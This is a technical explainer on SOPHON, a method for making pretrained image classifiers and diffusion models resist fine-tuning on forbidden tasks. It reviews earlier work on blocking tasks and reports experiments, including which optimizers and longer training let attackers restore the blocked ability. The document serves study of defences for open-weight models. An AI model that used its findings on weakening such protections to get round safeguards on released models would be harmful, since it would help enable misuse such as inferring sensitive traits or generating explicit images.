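# SOPHON: training pretrained models to resist fine-tuning on restricted tasks

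## Blocking a task before 2024, and why fine-tuning undid it

SOPHON is a training method that alters an image model before its release so that adapting it later to a forbidden task should be no easier than building a new model. Deng, Pang and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, described the method in *SOPHON* in April 2024 and presented it at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They took the name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an alien civilisation builds supercomputers called sophons to sabotage technological progress on Earth.

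### Pretrained models and open weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. To train one, a developer runs examples through it, measures the error with a loss function, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from random parameters, this can take a lot of data and computation. A pretrained model has already been trained on a broad dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a new task. Because the pretrained model already computes useful general features of its input, it usually needs fewer examples and steps than a new network would, and often ends up more accurate.

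Someone fine-tuning a model can keep the whole network or replace its last layer, which turns features into predictions, with a randomly initialized one. They can update every parameter or only some. They also choose an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), a learning rate (the size of each step) and a batch size (the number of examples per step). The defender controls none of these choices, so a defence against fine-tuning has to hold across all combinations of them.

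Companies and academic groups post many pretrained models on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where anyone can download the parameters and change them. The makers of these open-weight models lose control over later uses. Deng and colleagues worry that people will adapt them into classifiers that infer sensitive traits such as sexual orientation, or into image generators that produce sexually explicit or violent pictures. Such adaptation already happens with language models. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which someone fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan and then used it to post there.

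Henderson and colleagues review the ordinary safeguards, which do little once a model's parameters are public. A licence binds only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. Users can remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a few lines of code. Export controls on advanced chips may hinder pretraining, but fine-tuning can run on ordinary hardware. Meta vetted applicants for access to its Llama language model, but the weights leaked anyway. The remaining option is to build an obstacle into the parameters themselves.

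### Non-transferable learning

In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to build the restriction into a model's parameters. They mainly wanted to protect intellectual property, since the owner of an expensive model might want it to work only on authorised data. They also imagined a recommendation system, trained on adults, that would fail if a company applied it to teenagers.

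The method needs two sets of labelled data, one from the original domain, where the model should keep working, and one from the restricted domain, where it should fail. Write $L_S$ for the loss on the first and $L_A$ for the loss on the second. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_A).$$

Because the second term is subtracted, lowering $L$ means making fewer errors on the original domain and more on the restricted one. The weight $\alpha$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the two. Without the cap $\beta$, set to 1, training could keep lowering $L$ by making the restricted predictions ever worse while neglecting the original task. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a 2025 survey of the field by Hong, Xiang and Liu, treats most later methods as variants of this difference between two losses.

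Wang and colleagues saw a weakness in the simple version. An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier on top, which turns those numbers into a label. Training could satisfy the formula by changing mostly the top part. The features would then remain as useful as before, and somebody with a few labelled examples could retrain the classifier and recover the lost accuracy. So they multiplied the restricted loss by a measure of how far apart the features of the two domains lie:

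$$L_{\text{ntl}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_A L_{\text{dis}}), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \min(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}).$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. Here it is computed from a similarity score, $e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}$, for any two feature vectors $z$ and $z'$. It adds the average similarity within the original domain to the average within the restricted domain, then subtracts twice the average similarity across the two. The result is zero when the two sets of features have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions move apart. Because the distance multiplies the loss, training gains most from raising both.

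This works well on the model as released. Wang and colleagues tested every pairing of five collections of digit images, and accuracy on the restricted collection typically fell to around 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The largest drop was from 97.0% to 11.7%, while accuracy on the original domain fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

Every quantity in the formula describes the network only at its current parameters. A high $L_A$ means that the predictions are wrong now, but it does not measure how fast the loss would fall if somebody resumed training on restricted data. The distance term does not measure this either. It pushes the two domains apart, but within the restricted domain the features of a 3 and an 8 may still differ enough for a retrained classifier to separate them.

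Wang and colleagues' protection survived their fine-tuning tests, but they were testing whether an opponent could remove a hidden ownership mark, so they fine-tuned mainly on 30% of the model's own training data. An attacker who wants the restricted task will use labelled examples of that task. Hong and colleagues treat these as separate threats, and Deng and colleagues later confirmed that fine-tuning on restricted data restores the suppressed accuracy.

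Fine-tuning can also restore what was removed from an image generator. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) took versions of Stable Diffusion from which other researchers had erased an artist's style and fine-tuned them on 20 images of that style. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and takes little compute. The style came back within a few passes through the data.

### Meta-learning, forwards and in reverse

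To make a model resist fine-tuning, the training objective has to include the result of fine-tuning. A tool for this already existed, built for the opposite purpose. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted a starting point from which a network could learn any of a family of tasks from a handful of examples. Their method, known as MAML, has an inner and an outer step. The inner step imitates a user who fine-tunes the model on one task:

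$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the starting parameters, $\theta'$ for the parameters after one update, and $\alpha$ for the step size. The outer step measures the loss at $\theta'$, on fresh examples of the same task, and then adjusts $\theta$, the starting point, to make that later loss smaller:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}} L\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)\big).$$

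Repeating this over many tasks produces parameters that may perform poorly at first but improve quickly. The calculation takes a lot of computation because the outer gradient requires differentiating the inner one, which involves second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order approximation that omits them.

Changing one sign reverses the method, so that the outer step raises the loss at $\theta'$ instead of lowering it. Training then moves toward a starting point from which the simulated user's fine-tuning works poorly. The objective also needs a second term to preserve performance on the original task, because otherwise the easiest solution would be a network that fails at every task.

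Henderson and colleagues, with Finn among them, published this reversal in November 2022. They called the goal task blocking and the resulting networks self-destructing models. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats the following cycle. It takes the current model, attaches an output layer for the harmful task, and fine-tunes this copy for $K$ steps on harmful data. After each step it measures the harmful loss on a separate batch. It then updates the real model to raise the average of those losses while lowering the loss on the desired task:

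$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \left( \ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{h}_k \right),$$

where $\ell^{d}$ is the desired-task loss, $\ell^{h}_k$ the harmful-task loss after $k$ simulated steps, and $\eta$ the step size. Meanwhile the algorithm trains the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate in the opposite direction, so that the defence always faces a competent opponent. One further precaution deals with tasks that have only two possible answers. A model that is always wrong on such a task reveals as much as one that is always right, since an attacker can simply swap the labels. MLAC therefore refits the attacker's outputs before it measures the loss.

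Henderson and colleagues experimented with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to keep its ability to identify a person's profession but lose its usefulness for identifying gender. At first the biographies included pronouns, and a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Pretraining therefore gave an attacker almost no advantage to block, so they replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task harder.

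Each simulated attacker then had 50 tries at finding good fine-tuning settings and could tune them on the full evaluation set, which favours the attacker. At every dataset size, attackers who fine-tuned the MLAC model did about as well as they would have with a random network. An older technique that removes gender information from the features without simulating any fine-tuning made no visible difference. The number of simulated steps mattered, but 16 were enough to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000. The blocked model could still do the profession task, and after fine-tuning it beat ordinary BERT-tiny on it, though MLAC had trained on that task directly.

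This is good evidence that the reversal can work, but it covers only one tiny model and one pair of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how far the result extends. Henderson and colleagues left larger models to future work, along with stronger attackers who insert adapter layers into the network. They also noted that an attacker could reset parts of the network to escape the trap, but would lose some of the value of pretraining.

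Zheng and Yeh's IMMA, from November 2023, applied a similar reversal to text-to-image models. It alternates between simulating adaptation, with a single gradient step to save computation, and updating the model so that the adapted version is worse at the unwanted concept. At least two groups had therefore trained models against simulated fine-tuning before SOPHON appeared, but Deng and colleagues call their approach "a pioneering learning paradigm" and include neither work among their 55 references. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which addresses the same problem in language models, credits the concept to Henderson and colleagues. SOPHON has a stronger claim to novelty in its loss functions, which are designed to keep the reversed training stable, and in its tests on image classifiers and image generators. The conference's reviewers seem to have taken a similar view, since they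 filed its contribution under "a Valuable Step Forward in an Established Field".

### The problem SOPHON set

Deng and colleagues assume a fairly capable attacker, who has the released parameters and some data from the restricted domain, may know that SOPHON has altered the model, and may fine-tune it in any way. The defender acts once, before release, and can change the model's parameters freely, but must choose which tasks to forbid and collect examples of them. Collecting examples is a problem for the most harmful uses. Henderson and colleagues, whose method also requires it, warn that gathering harmful data carries risks and may distress the people who label it.

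The defender has three goals. Let $f_0$ be the original model, $f_\theta$ the protected one, and $\phi$ a fine-tuning procedure, with losses averaged over data from the original domain ($D_S$) or the restricted domain ($D_A$). Intactness means that the protected model performs about as well as before on its original task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_S} L(f_\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{D_S} L(f_0).$$

Non-transferability means that the protected model, as released, does far worse on the restricted task than the original model would after fine-tuning:

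$$\mathbb{E}_{D_A} L(f_\theta) \gg \mathbb{E}_{D_A} L(\phi(f_0)).$$

Non-fine-tunability extends this to the protected model after the attacker has fine-tuned it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_A} L(\phi(f_\theta)) \gg \mathbb{E}_{D_A} L(\phi(f_0)).$$

The published paper prints this last line with $f_\theta$ on both sides, which would require a quantity to be much larger than itself. The surrounding text makes sense only if the right side has the fine-tuned original model, as it does in the non-transferability condition. Non-transferability is then the special case in which the attacker's fine-tuning changes nothing.

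These inequalities compare the attacker's result with fine-tuning the unprotected model. Deng and colleagues also compare it with training from scratch, which is a stricter test. An attacker who finds the protected parameters unhelpful can discard them and train a randomly initialized model on the restricted data alone. No change to the released model can leave the attacker worse off than that, so the defender succeeds completely if fine-tuning takes at least as much effort as training from scratch. If the attacker does better than from scratch but worse than with the original model, Deng and colleagues count it as a partial success for the attacker. Henderson and colleagues had already used the same baseline in their definition of task blocking, where an ideal self-destructing model gives no advantage over a random network trained on the same amount of data.

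How much this protects a model depends on how hard the restricted task is to learn from scratch. A random network can learn to identify gender from pronouns with ten examples, so even a perfect defence would barely hinder an attacker on a task like that. The baseline also assumes that the attacker has no other pretrained model to use. Henderson and colleagues point out that access controls fail if one equally capable model is openly available. Altering a model's parameters has the same weakness, because an attacker can fine-tune someone else's unprotected model instead.

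## How SOPHON trains a model to resist fine-tuning

### The objective

Intactness, non-transferability and non-fine-tunability describe a finished model. To train one, Deng and colleagues need a single quantity that gradient descent can minimize. They begin with a constrained problem, which is to raise the restricted-domain loss after fine-tuning as far as possible while the original-domain loss grows by less than a small tolerance. This is very hard to solve, so they turn the constraint into a weighted term:

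$$\min_\theta\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\ \phi\sim\Phi}\, L\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big)\ +\ \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_S}\, L\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is a set of fine-tuning strategies and $\phi$ is one strategy drawn from it. The first term is the average loss on the restricted domain after fine-tuning, negated so that minimizing the expression raises that loss. The second term is the ordinary loss on the original domain, and $\mu$ sets its weight. Because the formula averages over strategies, a model could score well and still be vulnerable to one of them, and a real attacker can try several and keep the best result.

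Nobody can minimize this formula directly, because fine-tuning is itself an optimization that may run for thousands of steps, and no equation gives the resulting model in terms of $\theta$. Deng and colleagues also know of no simple measurement on the released parameters that reliably predicts performance after fine-tuning. They therefore fine-tune copies of the model themselves and use the results as feedback, as MAML does to make models easier to fine-tune.

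### The training loop

SOPHON starts from the pretrained parameters and repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the current model and pick a fine-tuning strategy at random.
2. Draw $K$ batches of restricted data for training the copy and $K$ more for testing it.
3. Fine-tune the copy for one step on a training batch, as an attacker would, then score it on a test batch. Do this $K$ times.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for $N$ strategies and add up all the scores.
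5. Update the released model's parameters so that the copies would have done worse, and discard the copies.
6. Train the released model on a batch from the original domain in the ordinary way.

In symbols, the total in step 4 is

$$L_{\text{FTS}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{i,k}\,L_\alpha(\vartheta_{i,k}),$$

where FTS stands for fine-tuning suppression, $\vartheta_{i,k}$ for the copy's parameters after $k$ steps of strategy $i$, $L_\alpha$ for the loss that scores the copy, and $\gamma_{i,k}$ for a weight. Deng and colleagues list no values for these weights among their default settings. They also print the copy's own fine-tuning problem as a maximization of its loss, which must be a slip, since an attacker wants that loss to be low.

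The simulated attackers are meant to be strong, so each one updates every parameter, which earlier research had found works better than training only a few layers. All of them use the Adam optimizer. Some start from the whole pretrained model, and others replace its final layer with a new, random one. The learning rate is one of five values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the batch size is one of five values from 50 to 250. These choices make 50 strategies. The simulation doesn't include attackers who use a different optimizer or freeze most of the network, so the defence has to generalize to them.

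Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) also scored the copy at every step in *How to train your MAML*. Ordinary MAML scores it only after the last step, which they found could make training unstable. In their illustration, two of three runs of the original method became erratic, while all three runs converged with a version that scored every step, among other changes. They attributed the instability to passing gradients back through the whole series of fine-tuning steps, where they can explode or vanish. SOPHON does not pass gradients back through those steps, so this reason hardly applies to it. Scoring every step still helps a defender, because training that counted only the result at step 50 would overlook an attacker who does well at step 20 and stops there.

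### What the first-order approximation discards

Step 5 needs the gradient of the scores with respect to the released parameters $\theta$, which affect the scores only through the fine-tuning. If the copy takes plain gradient steps of size $a$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_\alpha(\vartheta_k) = (I - aH_0)(I - aH_1)\cdots(I - aH_{k-1})\,\nabla L_\alpha(\vartheta_k).$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss after $j$ steps. Each factor describes how a small change in the parameters before one fine-tuning step alters the parameters after it. With 50 steps there are up to 50 factors, so the exact calculation is slow and uses a lot of memory.

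Deng and colleagues instead use the first-order approximation from the MAML paper, which replaces the whole product with $I$ (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018, *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*). SOPHON then computes the gradient at each fine-tuned copy, sums these gradients, and applies the sum to the released parameters.

This approximation in effect assumes that shifting the released parameters shifts every copy by the same amount. It ignores how the shift would change the attacker's gradients during fine-tuning, which is a substantial omission in a method meant to make fine-tuning fail. The full gradient could move the parameters toward starting points from which the attacker's steps are small or lead in the wrong direction. The approximate gradient mostly makes the model worse at the points that simulated attackers have just reached, and the method relies on the next cycle to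 determine where they go from the new starting point.

The first-order gradient indirectly retains some of the discarded information. Nichol and colleagues expanded both the full and first-order gradients for small step sizes. Both contain a term that, in ordinary MAML, aligns the gradients from different batches of one task, so that a step on one batch also helps with the others. This term is half as strong in the first-order gradient. With the sign reversed, it should make an attacker's step on one batch less useful for the rest of the task. However, the expansion assumes small total movement and the same loss in both stages, so it is only suggestive for SOPHON, which simulates 50 steps and can score them with a different loss.

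The approximation has little effect on ordinary MAML's accuracy. Finn and colleagues tested networks on five new image classes after one example of each, and accuracy was 48.07% with the approximation and 48.70% without it. With five examples of each class, the figures were 63.15% and 63.11%. The approximation made computation about 33% faster. Antoniou and colleagues warn that it can still hurt final performance. Both groups were training models to learn quickly, so their results may be a poor guide to training models to learn badly. Deng and colleagues concede that the approximation may make their algorithm less accurate, and they report no comparison with the full gradient. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) offers a possible compromise. It estimates the gradient without second derivatives by solving the fine-tuning problem at least twice, with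 small perturbations, and comparing the solutions. This saves memory but would add considerably to SOPHON's simulation time.

### Settings and cost

By default $K$ is 50 and the cycle runs 800 times. Deng and colleagues use three Nvidia A100 GPUs with one simulated attacker on each, so $N$ is 3. Every cycle makes one update against the restricted task, with a learning rate $\alpha$ of $3\times10^{-4}$, and one in favour of the original task, with a learning rate $\beta$ of $5\times10^{-4}$. Both updates use Adam. The total is

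$$3 \times 50 \times 800 = 120{,}000$$

simulated fine-tuning steps, each followed by a scoring pass, in return for 1,600 updates to the model that the defender will release. In the main classification tests, Deng and colleagues train their from-scratch comparison model for 5,000 steps. The defender therefore simulates 24 times as many steps as that model takes to train. Hong and colleagues list this heavy training cost among the method's drawbacks.

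Each simulated attack lasts only 50 steps, which Deng and colleagues chose as an approximation to the point where fine-tuning converges, but their own tests let attackers continue for 5,000. At the lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$, Adam will usually move a parameter by no more than about 0.00005 in 50 steps, so the attacker's copy of the model barely changes. Some of the simulated attackers are therefore much weaker than a real one who trains for longer. Henderson and colleagues had earlier trained a model against short simulated attacks, and it resisted much longer ones, but that model was far smaller.

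The algorithm does not use the weight $\mu$ from the objective. The balance between the two goals depends instead on the two learning rates and the number of updates of each kind in a cycle. This balance seems to need separate tuning for each loss function. In the example commands published with SOPHON's code, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 3 and 5 for one classification loss, 1 and 1 for the other, and 0.05 and 2 for the image generator.

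### Why raising the ordinary loss is unstable

The simulated attacker trains the copy with an ordinary loss, and the defender needs another loss, $L_\alpha$, to score the result. Deng and colleagues found that maximizing the attacker's loss, the obvious choice, tends to make the training fail.

For classification, the ordinary loss is cross-entropy. A classifier computes a number $z_i$, known as a logit, for each of $C$ classes, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

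$$\hat y_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose class 1 is the right answer. Cross-entropy is then $-\log \hat y_1$. Since $\hat y_1$ changes with its own logit at the rate $\hat y_1(1-\hat y_1)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_1} = -\frac{1}{\hat y_1}\cdot \hat y_1(1-\hat y_1) = \hat y_1 - 1.$$

In normal training, $\hat y_1$ rises toward 1, so this gradient shrinks toward zero and the model converges. A defender who raises the loss drives $\hat y_1$ toward 0, where the model is already failing and the gradient approaches its greatest size. This process has no natural stopping point, because $-\log \hat y_1$ goes to infinity as $\hat y_1$ goes to 0.

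Researchers who try to remove knowledge from language models have run into the same problem. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that raising a model's ordinary prediction loss soon makes it produce gibberish, because each training step can change its output by a constant amount. *BLADE* (2026) also contrasts this unbounded loss with a bounded one.

Deng and colleagues emphasize the growing gradient. That explains the problem well for plain gradient descent, where a larger gradient means a larger step. But SOPHON uses Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, removing much of the effect. The lack of a stopping point is therefore probably the more important cause.

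### Three replacement losses

The remedy is to pick a loss that the defender can minimize, with a definite floor. For classifiers Deng and colleagues offer two. Inverse cross-entropy replaces the probability of the right class with the probability of all the others:

$$L_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1-\hat y_1), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_1} = \frac{1}{1-\hat y_1}\cdot \hat y_1(1-\hat y_1) = \hat y_1.$$

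Lowering this loss reduces $\hat y_1$, as raising cross-entropy does, but the gradient on the corresponding logit shrinks toward 0 as $\hat y_1$ approaches 0. The gradients on the other logits, $-\hat y_i\hat y_1/(1-\hat y_1)$, also shrink toward 0.

The alternative is to make the model's output uninformative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and Deng and colleagues use it to pull the output toward the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of $1/C$:

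$$L_{\text{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log(C\hat y_j).$$

To find the gradient, differentiate each logarithm. The term for class $i$ contributes $-(1-\hat y_i)/C$, and each of the other $C-1$ terms contributes $\hat y_i/C$. The sum is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{KLU}}}{\partial z_i} = \hat y_i - \frac{1}{C},$$

which is zero when the probability equals $1/C$. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) later used a similar target, maximum entropy, for language models.

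For example, a model might at first give the right class a probability of 0.9 on a task with ten classes. Training against the task would lower this to 0.1, the level of a random guess. The table shows the size of the gradient on the right class's logit before and after this training.

| Loss | Gradient | Size at probability 0.9 | Size at probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, raised | $\hat y_1 - 1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
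| Inverse cross-entropy, lowered | $\hat y_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Divergence from uniform, lowered | $\hat y_1 - 0.1$ | 0.8 | 0 |

If the probability of the right answer fell further, to 0.01, the inverse loss would keep pushing it down with a gradient of 0.01, while the uniform loss would push it back up with a gradient of size 0.09. The inverse loss therefore favours a model that avoids the right answer, and the uniform loss favours one that gives every class the same probability. The difference matters most on a task with two classes, where an attacker could turn wrong answers into right ones by swapping the labels.

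These losses stabilize the defender's training, but they do not by themselves hinder an attacker, who still uses ordinary cross-entropy. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the attacker's gradient on that class's logit has size 0.9, which is a strong training signal. If fine-tuning still fails, the cause must be how the logits depend on the model's parameters, and only the simulated fine-tuning in the training loop can shape that dependence.

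Image generators need a different loss. SOPHON's version is for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a picture and the model makes a prediction $\hat\epsilon$ of that noise. The ordinary loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2$, whose gradient for each component is $2(\hat\epsilon_i-\epsilon_i)$. Raising this loss drives the prediction ever further from the truth, and the gradient grows without any limit, whereas the logit gradient of cross-entropy never exceeds 1. Deng and colleagues replace it with what they call the denial of service loss:

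$$L_{\text{DoS}} = \|\hat\epsilon\|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DoS}}}{\partial \hat\epsilon_i} = 2\hat\epsilon_i.$$

This loss is lowest when the model predicts no noise in restricted images and so cannot clean them up. Such a model would have an average squared error of about 1 per component, because each component of the true noise has a variance of 1.

Hong and colleagues group all three losses together because each replaces maximization with minimization toward a fixed target. They report in their review of the field that such methods converge better than those that simply maximize an error.

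### Evidence on stability

Deng and colleagues show five failed training runs with cross-entropy. In some, the loss became "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result, and in others it jumped abruptly and diverged. Inverse cross-entropy and the uniform loss stayed stable over 4,000 iterations, and the researchers saw no instability in more than 200 uses of the two. For the diffusion model, they show three failures with squared error, including one with several sudden drops to zero. The denial of service loss remained stable over 5,000 iterations.

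More than 200 uses without a failure is good evidence that the replacement losses for classification are dependable. The evidence against the ordinary losses is harder to judge because Deng and colleagues selected which failures to show and did not say how many attempts they made. The loss is still a more likely cause than the simulated fine-tuning, since Antoniou and colleagues saw no exploding or vanishing gradients in runs that began with first-order updates, and SOPHON uses such updates throughout. A capped loss like Wang and colleagues' is simpler and might also have worked, but Deng and colleagues do not test one against their replacements.

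### Choosing between the classification losses

Inverse cross-entropy requires the correct label for each restricted example, while the uniform loss requires only the example. Deng and colleagues argue that this difference also determines which tasks each loss blocks. In their example, a defender wants to stop a model from classifying photographs of faces by race. Inverse cross-entropy with race labels would suppress that task but could leave the model able to identify gender. The uniform loss would suppress every classification task on faces, so it suits a defender who wants to block all classification of one kind of input.

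SOPHON does not test this example, and there are reasons to doubt both parts of it. Race and gender classifiers may rely on many of the same facial features, in which case damage aimed at one could spread to the other. The uniform loss needs no labels to score a copy of the model, but the copy must first go through simulated fine-tuning, which does need labels for an ordinary classifier. A defender who has only race labels can simulate only attackers who want to predict race. An attacker with gender labels and a new final layer would fine-tune the network in a way the defender never simulated.

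## What the experiments showed, and what an independent test found

Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON on ordinary public image collections as stand-ins for the harmful tasks a real defender would forbid. They pretrained classifiers on ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from the larger ImageNet collection, then tried to block one of five other tasks. CIFAR-10, CINIC and STL contain small photographs in ten everyday categories such as animals and vehicles, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers. For image generation, they pretrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and tried to block two collections of faces, CelebA and FFHQ. The six architectures were five classifier designs and one diffusion network.

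Deng and colleagues split the training images of each restricted collection in half, giving one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. The attacker's images are therefore new to the defender but come from the same source, which makes the defender's job easier than it would be in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, object to this whole family of defences, arguing that developers cannot know what data later users will bring. Deng and colleagues could have checked whether the protection holds against data from another source by protecting a model against CIFAR-10 and attacking it with STL, which has similar classes, but they report no such test.

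The default attack fine-tunes the whole network for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 200 images per batch. It uses Momentum, an optimizer that adds part of the previous steps to each new one. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. They report 250 steps per epoch, which does not quite fit their data split. At 200 images per step, that makes 50,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 training set, when the attacker was meant to have only half. Either each "epoch" went through the attacker's half twice or the attacker also had the defender's images.

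### From ImageNette to CIFAR-10

The main test used CAFormer, a classifier with 53.9 million parameters. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNette before the attack and on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of three kinds of fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

| Starting point | ImageNette, before attack | CIFAR-10, whole network | CIFAR-10, whole network with new last layer | CIFAR-10, new last layer only |
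|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | – | 62.7% | – | – |
| Original model | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable model | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON model | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

Pretraining improves results by about 22 percentage points here, and non-transferable learning leaves that advantage intact. The SOPHON model ends up performing far worse than a network trained from scratch, so an attacker limited to these methods would do better to train a new network.

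The original model scored only 9.3% on CIFAR-10 before any fine-tuning, because its ten outputs stand for different classes. Low accuracy at release is therefore not evidence of resistance to fine-tuning in this test, and only the results after fine-tuning can show it.

Accuracy on the original task, ImageNette, fell from 99.6% for the original model to 96.2% for the SOPHON model. The drop is only a few percentage points, but on this easy task it means more than nine times as many errors, 19 instead of 2 on a test set of only 500 images.

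### Other tasks and architectures

With the same network and attack, SOPHON held on all five classification tasks:

| Restricted task | From scratch | Original model, fine-tuned | SOPHON model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 96.2% and 97.8%. The MNIST result would protect nobody, despite looking impressive, because an attacker could reach 98.4% by training from scratch. STL is a better test of the idea because it has few training images and pretraining raises an attacker's accuracy by 25 points.

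The other four classifiers were three sizes of ResNet, a common image network, and the older VGG design. On CIFAR-10, their protected versions finished with between 11.9% and 18.0% accuracy, with VGG the worst. For the smallest ResNet, pretraining again gave no advantage for SOPHON to block, since fine-tuning the original model gave 71.5% and training from scratch gave 72.1%.

Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models can better combine the two goals, because accuracy on ImageNette after protection mostly rises with the number of parameters. But the larger models were also more accurate before protection. SOPHON reduced accuracy by 3.4 points in the largest network and 4.2 in the smallest, with no steady trend between them. These results give little support for any forecast about models thousands of times larger.

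For the diffusion model, the measure is the squared error in predicting noise, which is about 1 for a model that predicts no noise. On CelebA, the original model's error began at 0.477 and fell to 0.445 by epoch 15 of fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch reached 0.479 after 20 epochs. The SOPHON model's error began at 0.990 and was still 0.705 after 20 epochs, and the model produced almost nothing recognisable when given noisy faces to clean up. Its error on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500.

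However, the error on faces was still falling when Deng and colleagues stopped the attack, from 0.750 to 0.705 in the last five epochs. An attacker who kept training might have reduced it much further.

### What the attacked models had learned

On SVHN, the attacked model scored exactly 19.6% at every checkpoint from the first epoch to the twentieth, in all five runs. On MNIST, it scored 11.3% through epoch 15. A model that was learning would not have such constant scores. They match the share of test images that show the digit 1, which is 5,099 of 26,032 (19.6%) in SVHN and 1,135 of 10,000 (11.35%) in MNIST, so the model was almost certainly answering "1" to every image. On CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common, a constant answer scores exactly 10.0%, and that score also appears repeatedly in the results.

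Fine-tuning had thus taught these models which answer was most common and nothing about the images. It failed more completely than the low accuracy alone suggests, but an attacker will easily notice that the model gives the same answer for every picture, then change the settings and try again.

Some other runs ended far below chance. When Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the SOPHON model ended at 0.9% on CIFAR-10 with a rate of $10^{-5}$, where guessing would give 10%. A model can be wrong that often only if its answers depend on the image. It need not recognise all ten classes, since calling every animal a truck and every vehicle a cat would make every answer wrong, but it must tell some of them apart. In those runs, the network still held useful information about the restricted images after SOPHON training, and ordinary fine-tuning at that rate failed to exploit it.

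### Optimizers and longer training

All the results so far come from attackers who used Momentum, nearly always at a low learning rate. The results differ with other optimizers, and the next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of them.

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Original model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 10 epochs | SOPHON model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
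| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

Deng and colleagues noticed that accuracy was still climbing with the last three optimizers, so they continued those runs for 30 more epochs. Adadelta and Adam then beat training from scratch by 10 to 13 points. The Adadelta attacker had recovered about 60% of the full advantage of pretraining, and the Adam attacker a little over 40%. The Adagrad runs averaged 49.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some of them must have reached high accuracy while others stayed low.

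Every simulated attacker in SOPHON's training used Adam, so an unfamiliar optimizer cannot explain Adam's success. A more likely reason is that the Adam attack ran longer than the simulated ones. Its accuracy began to rise only after ten epochs, or 2,500 steps, while the simulated attacks lasted 50 steps. But more time alone was not enough for Momentum, which finished at 9.9% after 20,000 steps in a test with batches of 50 images. Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, unlike Momentum, enlarge their steps when gradients have been small. This pattern would be expected if SOPHON leaves the network in a region where the restricted task produces very weak gradients.

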